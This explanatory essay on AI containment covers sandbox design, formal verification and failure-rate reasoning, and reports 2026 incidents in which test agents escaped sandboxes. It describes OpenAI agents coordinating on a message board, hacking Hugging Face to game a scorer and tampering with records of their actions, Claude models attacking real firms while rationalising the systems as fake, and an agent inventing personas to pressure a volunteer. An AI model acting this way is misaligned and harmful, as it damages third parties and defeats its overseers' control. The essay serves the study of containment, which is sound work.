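Security engineers try to make a breach slow and expensive, and to detect it in time to respond. They rarely promise a box that nothing can escape. A safe with the American rating TL-30, for example, has a door that professional testers failed to open in 30 minutes of work with hand and power tools. The testers could have opened it eventually, but the safe is good enough if an alarm brings a guard within half an hour.

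This is the best case for containment because it holds even if Bostrom is right that a confined superintelligence would get out sooner or later. The timing matters a great deal. A box with a 1% chance of failing in any given year would probably fail within a century, but the chance of it failing during a one-week test is only about one in 5,000. Developers don't need a box that lasts forever if they confine a new model for a week, study it, and then fix or delete it. They also choose the hardware and connections, and during a test they can switch everything off without cutting off customers.

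Engineers can estimate how often a hard disk fails, but nobody knows how to estimate a failure rate like the 1% when the opponent is cleverer than the engineers.

### What each barrier stops

Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access a task requires. The drug company's AI can read chemistry papers and run simulations, but it can't read staff email or change its own permissions. This limits the damage from mistakes and hijacked programs, whatever the AI's goals are. It doesn't stop the AI from misusing the access it has been given, and it depends on the software that enforces the permissions.

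An air gap stops any attack or leak that needs a network. It doesn't stop what people carry across the gap, including the AI's answers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) adds that developers may accidentally create connections while working around technical problems, and that computers give off radio emissions, which could carry information. Shielding against those emissions exists, but mostly in military buildings.

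A one-way data link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. An inward link lets the company supply the AI with new papers, but the AI can't send anything back along it. An outward link lets the AI deliver results, but outsiders can't use it to send the AI commands. A software bug can't reverse the direction, because the receiving end has no transmitter. But the company needs the AI's answers, so it needs an outward link, which can carry a harmful message as easily as a harmless one. Using one link in each direction amounts to an ordinary two-way connection, though it gives the company convenient places to check what passes through.

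Defence in depth combines several barriers, so a single bug isn't enough for an escape. It doesn't help with a weakness that all the barriers share, such as an administrator who holds every password. Nor does it help if the chemist who is meant to receive the AI's answers acts on a bad one.

### A container for testing

Babcock and colleagues tried to turn these principles into a design for testing AIs whose abilities and motives nobody yet knows. Developers test an AI to find out whether it is dangerous, but testing a dangerous AI may itself be dangerous.

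Their example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that set the score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. A much more capable AI might discover that the program running the game can record larger scores than the game itself can, and break out of the game to get one. It might then break out of that program too, onto a server with access to other computers. Its only goal throughout would have been a higher score. Ten years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to influence a score.

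The 2016 paper sets six requirements for a container:

- It blocks every unintended channel into or out of the AI.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that developers see what the AI really computed and not what it chose to show them.
- It runs reliable checks that shut the AI down if something goes wrong.
- It lets developers repeat a run exactly.
- It restores the hardware to a clean state after each test.
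- It keeps simultaneous tests from communicating.

An air gap helps with the first of these but does almost nothing for the rest. A disconnected AI could still tamper with the records people use to judge it. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they thought developers could build such a system mostly from existing parts.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database for security flaws in the main sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand an intelligence greater than a human's, so they recommended combining mechanisms that work in different ways.

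They also sorted containment by how much trouble it causes the developers:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little more than using a software library | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Specialized hardware; stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | A severe loss of usefulness | A handful of yes-or-no answers; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

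They doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence and expected competing developers to reject heavy containment. They mainly hoped medium containment would be enough for AIs of roughly human ability.

Some of their advice is out of date. They pointed out that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from, and could withhold books on psychology or computer security. Developers now train language models on a large part of the public internet, which contains plenty of both. But one objection to their proposals has also weakened, now that developers routinely run agents in sandboxes. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the proposals, objected that the language for describing such AIs and their containment was too undeveloped for practical use.

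Babcock and colleagues wanted to use containment to safely develop AIs with better properties, such as corrigibility. They agreed with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution, and never claimed that it could replace alignment, so their case is quite compatible with Bostrom's.

### Three layers and a million tries

Suppose the drug company puts three layers of protection around its AI, and each layer fails once in 100 tries. As with the three guards, if the failures are independent, all three layers fail together only once in a million tries, so three fairly poor barriers combine into a very good one.

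Now suppose the layers all run on the same kind of chip, and that a flaw in the chip defeats all of them at once in one try out of 1,000. The total chance of failure is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in 1,000, which is roughly a thousand times higher than without the shared flaw. Adding a fourth layer on the same chip would reduce the risk by only about a tenth of 1%, so the company would do much better to move an existing layer to different hardware.

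Even without a shared flaw, if each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an AI that makes a million independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike a human burglar, a program might get that many tries if nobody stopped it.

The figure of one failure in 100 is also doubtful. Engineers usually get such figures by running a system many times under normal conditions and counting the failures. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) puts modern commercial aviation at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. That rate is a useful guide for a passenger because a storm is no more likely when a plane's de-icing equipment has failed. An adversary, however, might wait for such a failure before attacking. If a layer fails once in 100 tries because it is offline for maintenance one hour in every 100, an adversary that knows the schedule can make every attempt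 during that hour.

An adversary may not need all three layers to fail at once. If it can get past one layer and stay there while it works on the next, it needs an average of 100 tries per layer, or 300 tries instead of a million. This is a good reason for the 2016 requirement to restore the hardware after each test, because a clean restart makes the AI begin again at the first layer.

These calculations can still help a company decide what to fix first, but multiplying three failure rates from ordinary use doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence will escape.

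### Locks and alarms

Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention in truly dangerous settings. He recalls that Butler Lampson, his former Microsoft colleague and the author of the 1973 paper on confinement, used to say that burglars stay away from your house because of the alarm, not the lock.

If a model's only defence is to refuse harmful requests, a malicious user can keep trying until one attempt works. If the developer also looks for suspicious use, every attempt also has to go unnoticed. Detection is also more useful than refusal when a request is ambiguous. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones. Refusing to answer would fail the 90%, whereas a developer can answer and investigate if other signs look worrying. Investigations also reveal new risks before they have caused much harm.

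Barak's cases are about people who misuse an AI, but his reasoning also applies to an AI that tries to escape. Suppose the keepers again notice one failed try in ten and then shut the AI down for good. With the company's three independent layers unchanged, the AI's chance of ever escaping is about one in 100,000, compared with 63% over a million unnoticed tries.

The comparison is weaker after the alarm goes off. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need months of laboratory work, which gives the police time to find them. An AI could copy itself to computers elsewhere in minutes, and might then be very hard to recover. Like the safe, containment has to hold for longer than people take to respond. Barak is convincing about human misuse, but an alarm would come too late if an AI could escape instantly. Monitors also miss things, and Babcock and colleagues warned that developers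 might ignore or disable one that seemed to give false alarms.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The company could also try to build a layer with no bugs, though testing alone can't show that it has none. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that decides which other programs may use the computer's memory and devices, so it is a natural place to enforce least privilege. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or nearly 27 lines for every line of code it covers. The project took about 25 person-years, including the design and many new tools.

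The researchers proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, so it can't crash or do anything undefined. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes how they later extended the proof to integrity and confidentiality. Roughly, this means a program can't change or learn anything without permission, which is close to what Lampson wanted for his rented payroll program. The proof doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because it concerns one particular kernel.

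But the proof relies on some assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about them:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches and address translation.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system leave it in a proper initial state.
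- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The seL4 project says outright that the last assumption is false. The proof for seL4, the best-known verified kernel, covers channels that use storage inside the kernel. It still does not cover channels that use timing, half a century after Lampson described one.

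The assumption about devices is especially problematic for AI because large models run on graphics processors, which normally read and write memory directly. Babcock and colleagues singled out the software that controls these processors as a considerable risk, because it is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware.

The proof's list of assumptions is still an advantage because it lets a reviewer concentrate on a few places where a mistake could remain, rather than distrust every line of the kernel. But the proof has to change whenever the code does. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that after the seL4 team added one feature, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

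### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend this approach to AI as a whole. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They call proof the only way to build AI that people can be sure of controlling.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write the specification with help from AI. A powerful AI then discovers how to do the task and writes the method as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets the specification. Computers check the proof before they run the code. Because checking a proof is reliable and takes little computation, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the code in use would not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. They also want hardware that won't run anything without a proof,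 and they would apply the same rule to physical equipment, such as a DNA synthesizer that won't operate without a proof of safety.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of such designs. Each combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both.

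Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof covers symbols, not the physical world where harm happens. NASA used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that a given physical machine is the one described in the proof.

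Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even small language models are far too large for today's verification tools. He adds that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He thinks proving that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

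*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. A model might reliably predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. If measurements start to diverge from the model's predictions, the system can switch to a simpler and safer controller. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that the 2023 proposal included narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens.

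These are good replies, but they don't establish certainty about a superintelligence. Engineers can set a temperature limit that works because they understand what makes things hot. But nobody can yet calculate a reliable upper limit on the harm a new AI-designed molecule might do in the human body, except perhaps a limit so cautious that it would rule out every drug.

The critics' main objection is much less damaging to containment, because a rule such as "this program cannot write to that part of memory" is a statement about a computer, and formal verification handles such statements best. Hatfield-Dodds himself broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. The drug company can reasonably hope to prove that its sandbox enforces the rules, but it has almost no hope of proving that the next molecule to come out of the sandbox is safe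 to take.

### AI finds flaws and writes proofs

Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that good security comes only from time and careful review by many independent experts. The case of HAWK in July 2026 suggests that such review may not be enough against AI. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a file, designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard.

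Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) notes that HAWK's team withdrew the scheme from consideration.

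Nobody had deployed HAWK, attacking its larger keys remains impractical, and the review is meant to find weaknesses before a scheme goes into use. But a real container would depend on a lot of software that has had much less scrutiny than HAWK. People may also struggle to keep up with what AI finds. In the same project, Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

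Defenders can use the same abilities. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days, including building the framework. The proof covers the start-up and assembly code and goes down to a detailed model of the processor, so it proves several things that the seL4 proof assumes. When the researchers changed the system's code, an agent could repair the proofs within several hours.

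They found 13 bugs during this work. They discovered one of them, in the standard formal model of the processor, when they couldn't complete part of the proof. An assumption about hardware can be wrong even when experts have written it down carefully.

The xv6 result doesn't yet provide a container the drug company could use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one program can't leak data to another, which is the property a container most needs. They were also heavily involved in the design, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

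Even so, the cost of proof seems to be falling quickly. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI could prove something the size of seL4 for roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million in computing charges. This assumes that the average price for benchmark problems would apply to a real kernel, which is uncertain. By comparison, the 25 person-years spent on seL4 would cost $5 million at $200,000 per person-year, although that includes design and tools as well as the proof. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), AI models completed 33 proofs for an operating system that human experts had not yet finished. On the hardest project, however, the best model completed only 41% of one set of tasks, at $96 each.

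AI that writes proofs could help defenders more than AI that finds bugs helps attackers. If the drug company's sandbox is ordinary code, a more intelligent opponent will probably find more ways through it. But if the company has a correct proof that the code has no such way through, the opponent has to find a mistake in the proof's assumptions or manipulate people, however intelligent it is.

Donaldson, who has worked on both verification and testing, points out that a proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but can't detect a mistake in the specification. Suppose a company's specification forbids the AI to use the network card but doesn't mention the printer. The AI could supply a flawless proof that its program obeys the specification, and the program could still use the printer. Donaldson concludes that people need to review and test specifications more carefully than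 ever when AI writes the proofs.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to make it easier to prove that software is correct. It originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified gatekeeper. In May 2026 its programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. The agency moved £18 million into tools that let AI agents produce verified software, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. In Keystone, one of the projects ARIA funds, Donaldson and others have only recently started trying to verify the software that runs language models for their users. As *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) observes, verified software is still the exception, so anyone who confines an AI today has to rely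 mostly on code that nobody has proved correct.

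## What did the 2026 escapes from test environments show?

OpenAI was relying on unproved code of this kind in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. A security firm also reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got online during a test that should have kept it offline. Only OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier, although news reports often called all of these incidents escapes. The other models used internet access that somebody had left open by mistake.

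### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with the filters on, accounted for roughly 5%.

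The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could reach an internal service that supplied software to the agents. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that those monitors weren't running on this test.

The trouble had started in May, during training, when OpenAI accidentally gave one agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could only get online, but it had no internet access. After working on the task for a long time, it tried to get online and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file from a protein database left a note asking other agents for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and started leaving their own. OpenAI had intended to keep the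 agents isolated from one another, but they could now communicate through the notes.

OpenAI's August technical report describes several occasions when its staff saw part of this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the internal service until it went down, and an investigation the next day found that they had taken administrator control of it.

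OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The people leading the response still didn't realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

### The break-in

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its servers. It took them less than 13 hours to get from the first server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

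They took four private code repositories, credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal services and a limited amount of other internal data. They also downloaded private files from CyberGym, a related hacking test, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the site's public models and datasets.

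Hugging Face was the first to recognize the attack, after its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know whose system it was. When its staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers instead.

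The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 19 July because agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and it contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, so the companies realized they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

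OpenAI took nine days after code first ran on Hugging Face's servers to work out that its own agents were responsible. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get administrator-level access.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

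### What were the agents after?

OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that the agents' main reason was stranger. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board during the period under investigation, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

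Many of these agents had tasks that they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this. The agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, though they had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

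OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the models were guarding against. The flags they already had would have passed, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

The agents behaved differently from one another, even when they ran on the same model. One recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and stopped. Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and carried on. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". These refusals are encouraging, but they didn't protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents went ahead. Good behaviour from most agents isn't enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of them at once.

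The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set its dates, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 to 13 July. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they were aware while editing that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Most public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

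### Doors left open

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest case was in April. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

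The runs took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude had to break into a fictional target to find a flag, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, realized that it was attacking a real company and didn't stop. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned beforehand that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.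 A newer research model broke into one company's application, concluded that it was real and stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but warned against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as both. Anthropic now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later description is fairer because, although effective containment would have prevented all three break-ins, Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real.

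Meta's case, which involved its model Muse Spark 1.1, came from the same mistake. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's security. According to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape". Meta has published far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether its model realized that the target was real.

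Kimi K3 did the least damage and attacked nobody. Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing how well the model could defend computer systems, and expected the sandbox to block outside access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and downloaded the test's files to look for the answers.

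Frontier had built its sandbox with free software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Frontier described the access as a leak, but the institute called its claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Either way, the connection was open. Despite its headline, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the model didn't need to hack anything.

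The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes another incident that month, during a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. This is one real example of a person resisting a persuasive AI, although the institute warned that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

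| Whose model | How it got online | Outside systems it broke into |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Overcame a barrier | Hugging Face, and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal |
| Anthropic | Access left open by mistake | Three organizations |
| Meta | Access left open by mistake | One company |
| Moonshot AI | Access left open by mistake | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by the UK institute | Access given deliberately | None known |

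These differences affect what developers should fix. Checking the network settings before each test would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta break-ins, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, because they used flaws nobody knew about. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler warn that lumping the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases together will lead to the wrong remedies.

### Leahy's account against the record

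Leahy's description of the Hugging Face break-in, as Ashby summarizes it, is mostly accurate. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software at both companies, nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and agents had been leaving each other notes for weeks. His claim that they wanted to steal the answers matches what OpenAI first said.

The sandbox was connected to an internal service that could reach the internet, so Ashby's summary is wrong to describe it as essentially a locked-down computer isolated from the internet. The escape was a failure of filtering, not of an air gap. This matters because an air gap is the barrier that people who believe in containment trust most.

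According to the summary, Hugging Face also initially suspected a state-backed attack from China or Russia. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face named no state and attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, though its staff may have suspected something else earlier. The comparison with elite NSA hackers, who would supposedly have needed "days, weeks, or months", makes the attack sound like the work of one brilliant machine, but about 700 agents took part over roughly three days. The speed is still impressive, but a fair comparison would be with a very large team.

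Leahy's explanation of the cause, reinforcement learning, has better support. OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Anthropic tested the idea by deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did Anthropic's public models. So reinforcement learning on badly designed tasks can produce the behaviour Leahy describes, but choosing tasks carefully seems to reduce it a lot.

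### Would a better sandbox have held them?

Others share Leahy's view that the incident reveals more than a badly built sandbox. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

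Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disagrees with this account. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She argues that it suits OpenAI to portray its models as having intentions of their own, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the AI hadn't "gone rogue" in the science-fiction sense. He was struck that it had treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal.

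OpenAI's own findings mostly support Khlaaf's view of this incident. All the agents shared a service that could reach the internet. Staff had seen agents misuse it in May, June and July, and each time they either restarted the tests or never stopped them. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. It also found that the instructions and software it uses with its public models can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. If the same reduction had applied here, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might never have formed a swarm, though a single agent can be enough to find a way out.

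The events of early July are the best evidence for Leahy's side. OpenAI had tested the sandbox. It then found a break-in, repaired the damage and closed the known routes, but the agents found new routes about a day after the tests resumed. Leahy expects a contest with a more capable opponent to go this way, with the defenders always fixing the previous hole. But OpenAI had kept the service that the agents were exploiting. It removed that service from the environment only after 20 July, and that kind of repair closes a whole class of routes at once.

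Leahy and Khlaaf would both have expected this sandbox to fail, so its failure can't show which of them is right about a much better one. There is less evidence about stronger sandboxes. After the incidents, Anthropic searched recent tests of its unreleased models for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find various configuration mistakes that models had used. This suggests that careless set-up is currently the more common problem, at least at Anthropic. The lack of breakouts is only modestly reassuring, because most of those models presumably weren't trying very hard to get out.

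None of these systems was a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, disrupted one another's work and took orders from strangers on a message board. If agents like these can get out of a leading company's sandbox, developers clearly need stronger sandboxes, but the break-in doesn't show even roughly how strong a sandbox would have to be to contain a superintelligence, or whether any sandbox could.

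Testers had told almost all of these models to hack something and had removed the safeguards against it. An AI that designs drugs would not be told to hack and usually would not have practiced it. But OpenAI's trouble began with two tasks that didn't involve hacking, one with a spreadsheet and one with a missing protein file, and a drug company's AI could easily face both. Impossible tasks may explain more of what happened than hacking tests do.

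The published cases are a biased sample too. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it looked for them, after the victims had missed them, so other developers may well have cases that nobody has discovered or disclosed. There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers rarely announce that a sandbox worked. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is unusual because it includes the uneventful runs, but it covers only hacking tests at one company.

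### OpenAI could still switch them off

Containment failed to keep the agents off the internet, but their model weights were not copied elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the weights kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI could stop the test once it had identified the agents. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

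This is very different from the superintelligence Leahy describes, which nobody could unplug. But it isn't strong evidence that the weights were secure. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and nothing published so far suggests that they tried to copy themselves. An AI with a reason to copy itself might have used the same administrator access to a research cluster to do it.

Whether a model can be switched off also depends on who has a copy of it. Frontier argues that Kimi K3 is more worrying than the American models, even though it hacked nobody, because anyone can download it. If a downloaded version broke into a company, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, couldn't shut it down.

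### The legal response

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, doesn't clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so that clause didn't require OpenAI to report it. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that tried to fool an automated scorer fit that description.

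California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own timeline is likely to matter in the case because it lists many earlier warning signs. A court could find that this break-in was foreseeable without deciding whether a more capable AI could be contained.

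Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. She said the incident raised fundamental questions about Meta's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual behaviour as it happens, and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Commission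 could regulate the models that customers use but not the tests in which developers switch off a model's safeguards.

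## Would companies pay the price of containment?

Even if engineers gave the drug company a box that nothing could escape, the company would still have to keep its AI inside while rivals connected theirs to laboratories, suppliers and the internet. Leahy predicted in 2023 that people wouldn't keep their AIs contained under these conditions. This prediction is easier to test than his claims about superintelligence, because companies are already deciding how much access to give their strongest models.

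### Three ways to run the same AI

The safest version of the drug-designing AI has no output at all. The company would be paying for nothing, because even if the AI found a perfect molecule, nobody would ever know.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a slightly more useful version, in which the AI runs in encrypted form and only someone with the key can read its answers. This gives the company firm control over who sees them. But nobody can tell whether an answer is worth decrypting without decrypting it, and computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing.

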